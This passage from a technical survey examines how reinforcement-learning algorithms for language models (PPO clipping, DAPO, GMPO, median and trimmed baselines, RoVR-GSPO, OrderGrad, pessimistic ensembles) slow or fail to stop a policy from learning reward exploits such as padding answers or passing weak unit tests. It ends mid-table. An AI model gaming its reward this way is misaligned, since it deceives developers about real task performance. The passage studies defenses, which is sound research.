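PPO's clip leaves the advantage at its full size and acts on $\rho$, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. For a response with a positive advantage, the gradient is

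$$\begin{cases} \rho A \, \nabla \log \pi & \text{if } \rho < 1+\epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

For a negative advantage, the push stops once the ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$.

The clip can only have an effect if the algorithm takes several steps on the same batch of rollouts, because on the first step the ratio is exactly 1 and no response is clipped. Suppose each unclipped step raises the logarithm of a response's probability by 0.05 times its advantage, and a round consists of eight steps. Without clipping, an exploit with an advantage of 2.65 would become 2.9 times as likely by the end of the round. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, its ratio reaches 1.30 on the second step, and the clip then stops it from rising further. A legitimate answer with an advantage of 0.5 doesn't pass 1.2 until the eighth step, when it reaches 1.22.

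In this example, the clip removes most of the exploit's lead within the round, even though the exploit's advantage is five times as large. With one step per round, the ratios would be 1.14 for the exploit and 1.03 for the legitimate answer, and the clip would affect neither. Fontana and colleagues note that GRPO-style training also converges with one step per round and suggest that the clip may be unnecessary.

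### From 1% to half of all responses

A cap on growth per round delays an exploit without stopping it, because each round starts again from the updated policy. If an exploit makes up 1% of responses and can grow by at most 20% per round, its share after $n$ rounds is at most $0.01 \times 1.2^n$. It reaches 50% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 50}{\ln 1.2} \approx 21.5,$$

that is, in the 22nd round.

| Largest growth per round | Rounds from 1% to 50% |
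|---|---|
| 10% | 42 |
| 20% | 22 |
| 28% | 16 |
| 40% | 12 |

Twenty-two rounds is not long for a PPO run. *ODIN*'s runs, for example, lasted 702 updates, or about 88 rounds for those with eight updates per round. A correct answer that starts at 1% is delayed just as long.

The calculation also treats a whole response as one action, but most language-model training applies the ratio to each token separately, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose an exploit depends on five uncertain tokens, each with a probability of about 0.4, so the sequence has a probability of about 1%. If each token's probability can grow by 20% in a round, the sequence can become $1.2^5 \approx 2.5$ times as likely each round, and it passes 50% in the fifth round.

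Even for one token, the ratio can change by more than 20%. A large step can carry it past the boundary before the clip takes effect, as in the eight-step example. All responses also share the same parameters, so updates for other samples can move a clipped response's ratio further out. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that this can happen and reports ratios above 4 in practice. It is especially likely for an exploit that appears in many responses, because an update that raises the probability of one copy also raises the probability of similar ones.

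The AdamW optimizer is a further cause because it keeps a running average of past gradients and continues to move in that direction after the current gradient has dropped to zero. Fontana and colleagues prove that this momentum can carry the policy beyond the clipping boundary. The clipped objective then provides no gradient to bring it back, so the drift can continue until the next round of rollouts.

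*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (GMPO; Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of extreme ratios. GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own ratio, while GMPO multiplies all the gradients in a response by the geometric mean of the response's ratios. If four tokens have ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 4, GRPO gives the last token four times the weight of the others, while GMPO gives all four a weight of 1.41. During training, the ratios stayed in a narrower range than under GRPO, even though GMPO allowed each one to vary from 0.67 to 1.49. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 59.3% to 63.4% for one 7-billion-parameter model, and by about 1.5 points for two others.

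GMPO leaves the advantage unchanged, so a single exploiting response in a group of eight still gets an advantage of 2.65. Zhao and colleagues tested GMPO for stability and accuracy but didn't measure reward exploitation.

### Why DAPO loosened the limit for rare tokens

A limit on relative growth allows rare tokens a much smaller absolute increase than common ones. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the clip doesn't restrict its increase. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) argued that a constant range hinders exploration because it is tightest on actions that the old policy rarely takes.

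This strictness helps defend against exploits, because a new exploit usually starts from rare tokens. *DAPO* (2025) treats it as a defect. In its early runs on competition mathematics, the policy quickly lost variety and gave nearly identical responses to some prompts. The tokens that reached the upper limit mostly had probabilities below 0.2. *DAPO* raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% but kept the lower limit at 20%, because loosening it would have let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero. The responses became more varied, and the score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 36 to 38.

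In the table above, the change lets an exploit go from 1% to 50% in 16 rounds instead of 22. That was probably a small risk in *DAPO*'s setting, because the reward compared a whole-number answer with the known solution, which leaves few ways to exploit it. A developer who trains against weak unit tests would take a larger risk for the same gain in variety.

DAPO's dynamic sampling also favors rare successes. It discards every group in which all responses pass or all fail, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. This change raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single step. If the policy never solves a prompt but exploits it in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain only failures and are discarded. Every remaining group contains at least one exploit, and in nearly all of these groups each exploit has an advantage of at least 1.7. If the training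 set has many such prompts, dynamic sampling therefore replaces some of the discarded groups with groups that contain high-advantage exploits.

Rare tokens also get a larger push for a reason unrelated to the advantage. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, show that the size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. For equal advantages, a token at 0.01 gets about ten times the gradient of a token at 0.9. They multiply each token's advantage by

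$$\alpha\pi + (1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the rare token keeps 50.5% of its advantage and the common one 95%. On logic puzzles this improved a small model's performance by 35.9% over plain GRPO. The result suggests that damping rare tokens need not harm learning, though it comes from a task with reliable rewards. *DAPO* and this method pull in opposite directions, and both report better accuracy, so accuracy alone gives no clear guide to how strictly a developer should treat rare tokens.

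### Does tighter clipping reduce exploitation?

*ODIN* tested PPO clipping limits of 10%, 20% and 40% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The reward model favored long answers, so Vicuna could exploit it by padding. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 300 prompts. *ODIN* then compared the highest score each setting reached at a given average length, so that a setting would gain nothing by merely slowing training.

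Without reward clipping, a tighter limit improved the score by about 2.5 points, which on *ODIN*'s scale is a net gain of seven or eight wins in 300 comparisons. With reward clipping, the pattern disappeared, and limits of 10% and 40% both did better than 20%. These results could come from a small but real effect or from noise in the search over other settings.

A second result from *ODIN* makes the clip look less important. With only one step per round, the clip had no effect, yet the model scored higher near its original answer length than with several steps. More steps on old rollouts also tended to produce longer answers. Sampling new rollouts after each update may therefore protect better against reward exploitation than clipping several updates on the same rollouts.

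Stronger evidence comes from image generation. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, studied models that create an image by removing noise in a series of steps. At each step the model draws from a Gaussian distribution, and the logarithm of the ratio is then negative on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \rho] = -\frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2\,dt},$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the change in the distribution's mean since sampling and $\sigma^2 dt$ is its variance. In the existing method, Flow-GRPO, this shift kept ratios away from the upper limit. The share of samples clipped from above was zero, so nothing restrained the push on high-scoring images. The proxy reward kept rising while the images lost detail and variety.

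GRPO-Guard adds the missing amount back to the logarithm and rescales it, so that ratios center on 1 and vary by similar amounts at every step, which lets the upper limit take effect. The table compares the methods after the same number of training steps. The gold score is the average of three image-quality models not used in the reward, scaled so that the untrained model scores 1.

| Image model and proxy task | Proxy, standard | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, standard | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
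|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, following instructions | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, human preference | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| SD3.5-M, rendering text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Flux.1-dev, following instructions | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev, rendering text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

In all five comparisons, GRPO-Guard had a higher gold score at nearly the same proxy reward. Slower learning can't easily explain that, because a slower run would have had a lower proxy reward. Human evaluators also preferred GRPO-Guard's images in comparisons of 100 pairs on the instruction and text tasks.

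Wang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, by a factor of three on SD3.5-M, and balanced the gradients across the noise-removal steps, so the clip isn't the only difference. In an ablation on text rendering, correcting the average ratio greatly reduced the fall in the gold score, and evening out its variation reduced the fall further. The second change also slightly slowed the proxy reward's growth, because more high-advantage samples reached the upper limit. These results make the clip a likely contributor, but confirming this would require an experiment that changes only the upper limit.

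Restoring the clip also didn't eliminate exploitation. On SD3.5-M's instruction task, the gold score still ended 11% below the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that clipping can't remove reward hacking that comes from flaws in the reward model, and suggest a larger reward model as the next step.

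## Medians, trimming and other robust estimators

GRPO computes advantages from the mean and standard deviation of a group's scores, and a single extreme score can move both without limit. Robust statistics offers replacements that a few extreme values can't move far. These keep an exploit's score from distorting the advantages of the legitimate answers in its group. Some also reduce the exploit's own advantage, but others increase it.

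### Robust estimators and their breakdown points

The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For a mean of five values it is 1/5, because replacing one value can move the mean by any amount. The table applies six estimators to the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, where the 20 comes from an exploit.

| Estimator | How to compute it | Result | Breakdown point |
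|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the values and divide by their number | 6 | 1/5 |
| Median | Take the middle value | 3 | 3/5 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest value, average the rest | 3 | 2/5 |
| M-estimator | Find the $\theta$ that minimizes $\sum_i \rho(x_i - \theta)$ | 3.06 | 3/5 |
| Standard deviation | Take the root of the mean squared distance from the mean | 7.07 | 1/5 |
| Median absolute deviation (MAD) | Take the median distance from the median | 1 | 3/5 |

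The function $\rho$ in an M-estimator sets the cost of missing a value by a given distance. Squared distance gives the mean, and absolute distance gives the median. The table uses a compromise between them,

$$\rho(u) = \sqrt{1 + (u/c)^2} - 1,$$

with $c = 1$. It behaves like the square for small distances and like the absolute value for large ones. If the exploit scored 2,000 instead of 20, the mean would rise from 6 to 402, but this M-estimate would rise by only about 0.001.

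With large samples, no estimator of a typical value can have a breakdown point above one half if adding a constant to all the data adds the same constant to the estimate. If half the rewards lie near 3 and half near 20, it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which half to trust.

Robust estimators also lose precision relative to the mean when there are no outliers. For large samples of Gaussian data, the median's variance is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times the mean's, so a median of 16 rewards is only about as precise as a mean of ten.

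### Five rewards, one of them an outlier

Four ways of turning the same five rewards into advantages give very different results:

| Reward | Mean and standard deviation | Median and MAD | Robust center, ordinary spread | Robust center, bounded residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.71 | −2 | −0.27 | −1.20 |
| 2 | −0.57 | −1 | −0.14 | −0.97 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −0.28 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
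| 20 | 1.98 | 17 | 2.21 | 1.33 |

With the mean and standard deviation, the exploit's advantage is 1.98, just under the limit of 2 for a group of five. The best legitimate answer, which scores 4, gets a negative advantage because the exploit has pulled the mean up to 6. Using the median and MAD instead raises that answer's advantage to 1, but it also raises the exploit's advantage to 17, because the divisor no longer grows with the outlier.

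The third column subtracts the M-estimate and divides by the root mean square of the residuals. The 4's advantage has the right sign again but is tiny, and the exploit's advantage is larger than under GRPO. The last column bounds each response's distance from the center, which keeps the exploit's advantage to about one and a half times that of the 4.

Li and colleagues proved that replacing the center alone can't solve the problem. Suppose a robust center $m$ stays fixed while one reward grows, and every response's distance from $m$ is divided by the same $d$. If $d$ stays bounded, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. To keep that advantage bounded, $d$ must grow as fast as the outlier, and then every other advantage shrinks to zero. The algorithm therefore has to change the outlier's distance before dividing by $d$.

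A new baseline also does less for the legitimate answers than the sign of their advantages suggests. Before any division, the exploit leads the 4 by 16 points whether the algorithm subtracts the mean (14 against −2) or the median (17 against 1). A higher baseline pushes the exploit up less but pushes everything else down more, and since probabilities must add up to 1, the exploit gains from both. For any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled response,

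$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\phi \sum_y \pi_\phi(y \mid x) = 0.$$

A baseline that doesn't depend on the response's own score changes how noisy the updates are, but on average they still raise the same proxy reward. A median that includes that score meets this condition only approximately. An algorithm must bound, trim or reweight something to stop favoring the exploit.

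Trimming the update is the most drastic option. If the algorithm drops the lowest and highest rewards from the loss and standardizes the other three, the answers that score 2, 3 and 4 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update then doesn't reinforce the exploit, but it also wouldn't reinforce an excellent answer that scored 20. Trimming only the baseline still reinforces the exploit, because the trimmed mean is 3, the same as the median, and the exploit's reward is 17 points above it.

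### MC-GRPO: a median baseline for small groups

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, put the median and MAD into GRPO to make training work with very few rollouts per prompt. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{median}(r)}{\operatorname{MAD}(r) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method samples one extra response, which makes the group's size odd. One response is then the median and has an advantage of zero, so the algorithm can leave it out of the update. The number of responses that contribute to the gradient stays the same as in ordinary GRPO.

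Kim's motivation is the kind of error that gave the 4 a negative advantage. Kim calls this a sign flip, meaning that a response's advantage has a different sign in a small group than it would in a large one. To measure how often this happens, Kim sampled 128 responses for each of 250 prompts, used all 128 to set the reference sign, and repeatedly drew groups of two, four or eight. On three combinations of model and dataset, flips were most common in groups of two and four, and a median baseline produced fewer flips than a mean. Kim also reversed some of the signs during training, and reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

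The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The middle column shows a control that samples an extra response, keeps the mean baseline, and then drops the response with the smallest advantage.

| Responses in the update | GRPO | GRPO with an extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92% | 79.68% | 83.54% |
| 4 | 81.34% | 80.36% | 84.01% |
| 8 | 84.53% | 83.25% | 84.60% |

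With two responses in the update, MC-GRPO comes within about a point of GRPO with eight. The control suggests that the extra sample doesn't explain this. But Kim's tables differ on whether the 83.54% run sampled three or four responses per prompt, and with four, the control would not match MC-GRPO. Under the sign-flip explanation, the gain should fade in larger groups, but it doesn't always. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a harder set of problems, the gain was 3.1 points with two responses and still 2.6 with eight.

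The gain probably comes from the median baseline rather than from dividing by the MAD. Adding a median baseline to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by a measure of spread, raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 79.15% to 85.36% with two responses per prompt.

With pass/fail rewards, dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) can produce extremely large advantages. In any odd-sized group, more than half of the responses share the same score, so that score is the median and the MAD is zero. Suppose eight responses fail and a ninth passes by exploiting the tests. The failures get an advantage of zero, and the exploit gets $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, that advantage is 10,000. Gradient clipping or Adam would offset much of the excess, but the group's entire update would still come from the exploit.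 Under GRPO, the exploit accounts for half of the group's total absolute advantage.

Kim measured only accuracy on mathematics, with rewards that compare the answer with a known solution. The sign-flip rate can't be used to measure exploitation, because the reference signs come from the same proxy reward. If an exploit scores above the average of the 128 responses, a positive sign counts as correct.

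### RoVR-GSPO: bounding the residual

Li and colleagues based RoVR-GSPO on the conclusion that a robust center isn't enough. It extends GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for each whole response by taking the geometric mean of its token ratios.

The method first divides a group's rewards into blocks and computes an M-estimate for each block. It then combines these estimates through a refinement of the median that uses several quantiles, which recovers most of the precision that a plain median loses. With one block, the result is just the M-estimate. Call the resulting center $\hat\theta$. Each reward's residual, $u = r_i - \hat\theta$, then passes through the map

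$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}},$$

which leaves small residuals almost unchanged and keeps large ones between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. Finally, the method divides by the root mean square of the mapped residuals. The last column of the five-reward table shows the result for one block and $\kappa = 1$. An exploit that scored 2,000 would get almost the same advantage there as one that scored 20.

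In simulations with 128 values, this center had about 14% more variance than the mean on clean Gaussian data, but 38% less on heavy-tailed data. When Li and colleagues shifted 16 of the 128 values up by 8 and spread them across the blocks, its typical error was 0.27, compared with about 1 for the mean. The method can guarantee protection only when most values are clean. It needs at least nine responses to tolerate one bad block and one bad value in each of the other blocks, which is more than the usual group of eight.

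To test the advantages separately from training, Li and colleagues took 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses, scored by a learned reward model, and moved one reward in each group up or down by up to 16 standard deviations of the whole reward stream. They then measured how much of the original difference among the other 15 advantages remained.

| Method | Growth of the divisor | Difference retained |
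|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.4 times | 3.6% |
| Robust center only | 28.2 times | 3.5% |
| Robust center and bounded residual | 1.9 times | 52.0% |

The shift moved the mean by one standard deviation and the robust center by only 0.06. But the outlier still inflated the divisor, so replacing only the center preserved no more of the useful signal than GRPO did.

The full method still lost almost half of that signal, probably because its bound was loose for these data. Rewards within a typical group had a standard deviation of about 0.165, while $\kappa$ was 1, so an outlier could still lie about six standard deviations from the center. These figures imply that a large positive outlier kept an advantage of roughly 3.2, compared with a maximum of 3.75 under the version of GRPO in this test. The method mainly protected the other answers and did much less to reduce the outlier's own advantage. A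 smaller $\kappa$ would reduce that advantage further, but would also shrink the differences between ordinary answers and very good ones.

Training with RoVR-GSPO gave higher average accuracy than training with GSPO in all 20 combinations of model, reward and mathematics benchmark, over three runs each. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average gain was 2.1 points with a rule that checked answers and 4.0 points with a learned reward model. One would expect a larger gain with the learned model if robustness to noisy scores was helping.

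Much of that gain came from another change in RoVR-GSPO, which replaces GSPO's average over token ratios with a robust one. With the learned reward, changing only the advantages raised average accuracy by 1.0 point, and changing only the token averages raised it by 2.2.

Li and colleagues didn't count exploits or compare true quality at equal proxy reward. They did have two independent checks on the result: they measured accuracy after training with a learned reward, and they evaluated summaries with a different quality measure from the one used in training. Both checks show better answers after training, but neither shows whether GSPO was exploiting its reward in the first place.

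### Trimming the objective with OrderGrad

A trimmed baseline leaves the training objective unchanged, but an algorithm can also trim the objective itself. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, describe a general way to do this. Draw $k$ responses, sort their rewards from lowest to highest as $R_{(1)}, \dots, R_{(k)}$, and maximize

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j R_{(j)}\Big].$$

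The weights $\alpha_j$ determine how much each rank counts. Equal weights of $1/k$ give the ordinary mean reward. Setting the weights on the lowest and highest ranks to zero gives a trimmed mean, and putting all the weight on the middle rank gives the median. A winsorized mean replaces the extreme values with the nearest remaining values.

To turn this objective into an update, OrderGrad uses every subset of $k$ responses from a larger group. A response's advantage is the average value of the objective over the subsets that contain it, minus the average over those that don't. Parmas and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is unbiased for the chosen objective.

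Among the subsets of three drawn from the five rewards, the six that contain the exploit have medians of 2, 3, 4, 3, 4 and 4, which average 3.33. The four without it have medians of 2, 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.5. The exploit's advantage is the difference, 0.83. The answer that scores 4 also gets 0.83, the answer that scores 3 gets 0, and the answers that score 1 and 2 each get −0.83. The exploit's huge score no longer gives it an outsized advantage, but the update still reinforces it as strongly as the best legitimate answer.

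The effect on pass/fail rewards is stronger. If the policy passes with probability $p$, the median of three is a pass whenever at least two of the three pass. The objective and its slope are

$$J(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3, \qquad J'(p) = 6p(1-p).$$

The ordinary objective, $p$, has a slope of 1 at every pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, the median objective's slope is about 0.06, so a small improvement counts for about one seventeenth as much as it does under the ordinary objective. At 50%, the median objective's slope is 1.5. If only one response in a group of eight passes, no subset of three has two passes, so every advantage is zero.

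This delays a new exploit considerably. If the policy finds an exploit in 1% of its attempts and never solves the prompt legitimately, a group of eight contains at least one pass 7.7% of the time but two or more only 0.27%. Legitimate solutions to very hard problems face the same delay. Once the exploit is common, the objective reinforces it more strongly than the mean would.

Parmas and colleagues tested trimmed and median objectives on a regression problem. The model had to recover a straight line after they replaced 12% of the training labels with labels from a different line. The mean squared error on clean data was 1.1 when they trained on the mean, 0.066 with the trimmed objective and 0.064 with the median. Noise in the clean labels accounts for about 0.0625, so both robust objectives came close to the lowest expected error. The experiment measured accuracy under corruption, and the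 corrupted share stayed at 12% whatever the model learned.

Parmas and colleagues used the opposite weighting in their language-model experiments. They drew four responses, rewarded correct mathematical answers, and optimized the average of the top two rewards. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts rose from 71.9% under GRPO to 81.0%, while accuracy on a single attempt barely changed. Emphasizing rare successes therefore brought a substantial benefit, and a trimmed objective would suppress those successes. The reward left little room for exploits, and they didn't measure any.

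### Damping extreme tokens

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Extreme Tokens*, apply the same idea to single tokens. They wanted to stabilize the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Earlier theory links changes in entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. For token $t$ of response $i$, they compute that token's contribution,

$$c_{i,t} = \big(\log \pi(y_{i,t}) - \overline{\log \pi}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big),$$

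where the bars denote averages. They then multiply the token's advantage by a weight that falls as its contribution grows relative to $\sigma$, the contributions' standard deviation across all tokens:

$$w_{i,t} = e^{-c_{i,t}^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Finally, they rescale the weights to average 1. Before rescaling, the weight is 0.61 for an advantage one standard deviation from zero and 0.01 for an advantage three standard deviations from zero.

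The weight is smallest for rare tokens in responses with extreme advantages. For example, if only one response in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. If the average log-probability is −0.5 and $\sigma$ is 2, a token in that response with a probability of 1% contributes about −10.9, and its weight is practically zero. A token with a probability of 90% keeps 87% of its advantage. In a failed response, where the advantage is −0.38, a 1% token keeps 74% of its advantage.

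A new exploit often depends on a few rare tokens, so this rule could slow it down, but it would also damp the rare tokens in a rare correct solution. Yang and colleagues' rule damps rare tokens based only on their probability, while this one damps them more when the advantage is large.

Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.6% under GRPO to 55.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 44.1% to 46.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Four more correct answers there account for 2 of the smaller model's 2.7 points. Each model's accuracy fell slightly on one of the other four benchmarks.

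The evidence on stability is more convincing. Between steps 100 and 200, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.0% to 79.8% under GRPO, but only from 87.0% to 86.4% with the reweighting. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline under GRPO to unstable entropy. They didn't test whether the model had found exploits, so the result doesn't show that the reweighting prevents them.

### A guarantee for a small corrupted fraction

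The methods so far come with accuracy results or guarantees about one step of the calculation. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved a guarantee about the final policy. They assume an adversary who sees the whole training process and can replace the reward and the next state with anything, but in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training episodes.

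Their Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) estimates the value of actions by linear regression and removes suspicious episodes as it does so. The filter, called SEVER, works in a loop:

1. Fit the regression to the remaining data.
2. Compute how strongly each data point pulls on the fit, and find the direction in which these pulls vary most.
3. If the variation is larger than clean data should produce, remove points with extreme pulls in that direction and repeat.

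Under assumptions that include a linear value function and a starting distribution that covers the important states, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most of order

$$\varepsilon^{1/4},$$

however large the false rewards are. If the false rewards stay between 0 and 1, even the unfiltered algorithm achieves order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. A bound on the reward is thus a robust method in its own right, with a better guarantee than filtering unbounded rewards. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee better than order $\varepsilon$, because an adversary can make one environment look like another with a different best policy.

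The theorem shows how the damage scales with $\varepsilon$, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy at realistic values. Cutting the corrupted fraction from 1% to 0.01% shrinks $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ by a factor of only 3.2. The bound also contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for a discount of 0.99, whereas the total reward in that setting is at most 100.

FPG performed better in experiments than the theory guaranteed. On six simulated robot-control tasks, Zhang and colleagues reversed the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. Standard training failed on all six, but a neural-network version of FPG performed about as well as it did without the attack. Under a stronger attack, a simulated running robot learned to run backward with standard training but still learned to run forward with FPG. On the hardest task, the filter detected corrupted episodes more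 easily as their rewards became more extreme, though distortions of up to four times did little harm even to standard training.

These tests measured true reward, so they are closer to a test of exploitation than the accuracy results for language models are. But the corruption came from outside at a fixed rate, and the policy could not earn more false reward by changing its behavior, the way it can with an exploit.

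An exploit fits the definition at first. It can be modeled as an adversary who inflates the reward whenever the policy takes a certain action, which the definition allows as long as the policy rarely takes it. But the false reward makes the policy take the action more often. In the earlier example, where an exploit spreads from 1% to half of responses in 22 rounds, exploits make up about 12% of all rollouts from those rounds. SEVER works only when the fraction of corrupted data is below some constant, and the exploit's share keeps rising.

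### When exploits become the majority

The table shows a group of nine responses as the number of exploits in it increases. Legitimate answers score between 1 and 5, and exploits score between 18 and 22. The table compares the advantage of the best legitimate answer, which scores 5, with that of an exploit that scores 20.

| Exploits among nine | Median | Answer scoring 5, median and MAD | Exploit scoring 20, median and MAD | Answer scoring 5, GRPO | Exploit scoring 20, GRPO |
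|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 0.02 | 2.76 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 3.75 | −0.65 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 18 | −3.25 | 0.5 | −0.92 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 20 | −15 | 0 | −2.75 | 0.34 |

(The nine scores are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 20 in the first row; 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 19, 20, 20 and 21 in the second; 2, 3, 4, 5, 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 in the third; and 5, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21 and 22 in the last.)

With one exploit, the median lies among the legitimate answers, and the best legitimate answer gets a clearly positive advantage. With five, the median is an exploit's score. In the last row, the typical exploit has an advantage of zero, and the one legitimate answer is now the outlier, with an advantage of −15. GRPO also gives that answer a negative advantage, but its normalization limits it to −2.75.

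The protection fails before the exploits reach a majority. With four exploits, the median rises to 5, the highest legitimate score, so no legitimate answer gets a positive advantage. In a real run, the reversal would happen earlier on some prompts than on others. If 30% of responses are exploits, about 10% of groups of nine contain at least five exploits, and at 40%, about 27% do.

Neither bounding nor trimming prevents the reversal. Bounding the residual would reduce the penalty on the last legitimate answer, but that answer would still have the most negative advantage in its group. Trimming the lowest and highest scores from the update would discard that answer and the best-scoring exploit, leaving seven exploits to train on. With pass/fail rewards, a legitimate answer that fails among eight successful exploits would get $-1/\varepsilon$ under MC-GRPO's formula, and the whole update would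 come from that answer.

Robust estimators are therefore most useful early in training, while exploits are still rare, and only if they also limit the outlier's own effect on the policy update. Once exploits are common, a defense needs evidence other than the score, such as what SignCert-PO uses, or a reference that doesn't change with the policy.

A developer could create such a reference by computing the median and MAD from responses sampled before training. In the example, the median and MAD would stay at 3 and 1, so an exploit that scores 20 would lie 17 deviations above the median however common it became. This amounts to a fixed ceiling and has the same drawback. If training taught the model to write legitimate answers that score 8, they would lie five deviations above the old median, and a cutoff at four would stop the model from learning from them.

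## Pessimistic reward estimates

Pessimistic methods lower a response's score by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, so two responses that both score 9 can end up with different rewards. The same approach picks the right box in the earlier example with ten boxes of coins, because subtracting each label's possible error leaves the exact label at 50 but lowers 60 to 60 − 19 = 41.

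The usual form is the *lower confidence bound*,

$$r_{\text{low}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - k\,u(x,y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $u$ is its uncertainty and $k$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose a good answer scores 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and an exploit in a style that the reward model has rarely seen scores 9 with an uncertainty of 3. With $k = 2$, they get 4 and 3. The exploit now ranks below the good answer, and GRPO's standardization can't restore its lead. An excellent answer in an equally unfamiliar style would also lose 6 points.

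### Why pessimism works offline

The case for pessimism is clearest in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed record of past decisions. If a few lucky results in that record make a bad action look good, the agent can't test the action and correct its estimate. A reward model for language has a similar problem, because annotators compare a fixed set of responses and training then moves the policy toward responses they never saw.

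Suppose every estimate lies within its stated uncertainty of the true reward $r^*$, so that $|\hat r(a) - r^*(a)| \le u(a)$ for every action $a$. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the action with the highest lower bound, using $k = 1$. Then

$$r^*(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - u(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - u(a^*) \;\ge\; r^*(a^*) - 2u(a^*).$$

The pessimistic agent therefore loses at most $2u(a^*)$, however wrong the estimates for the other actions are. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate can lose as much as $u(a^*) + u(\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ is now the action this agent picks. It tends to pick actions whose estimates have large errors.

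*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a version of this for sequences of decisions. It bounds the loss at twice the total uncertainty along the path that the best policy would take, so the data must cover good behavior but not every possible action. If the record contains the best action 100 times and single results have a standard deviation of 1, an uncertainty of two standard errors is 0.2, and the loss is at most about 0.4. If the record never contains the best action, the bound gives no useful guarantee and the agent chooses a familiar action instead.

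Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies pessimism without estimating uncertainty. It adds this term to the loss that trains the value estimates $Q$:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

The distribution $\mu$ favors actions with high current estimates. Minimizing the term lowers the estimates of those actions and raises the estimates of recorded actions, so an action keeps a high estimate only if the data support it.

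Both methods protect against errors caused by too little data, but much less against a flawed test suite that passes the same exploit every time. After a few hundred attempts, an agent can predict the exploit's reward precisely, even though that reward is false.

### Three reward models and two exploits

An ordinary reward model outputs one number, with no estimate of its own error. Researchers therefore trained several models on the same preferences and treated their disagreement as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean of the models' scores with two pessimistic rules. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, and the variance-penalized rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

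$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar R - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar R)^2.$$

The table applies the three rules to three models, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
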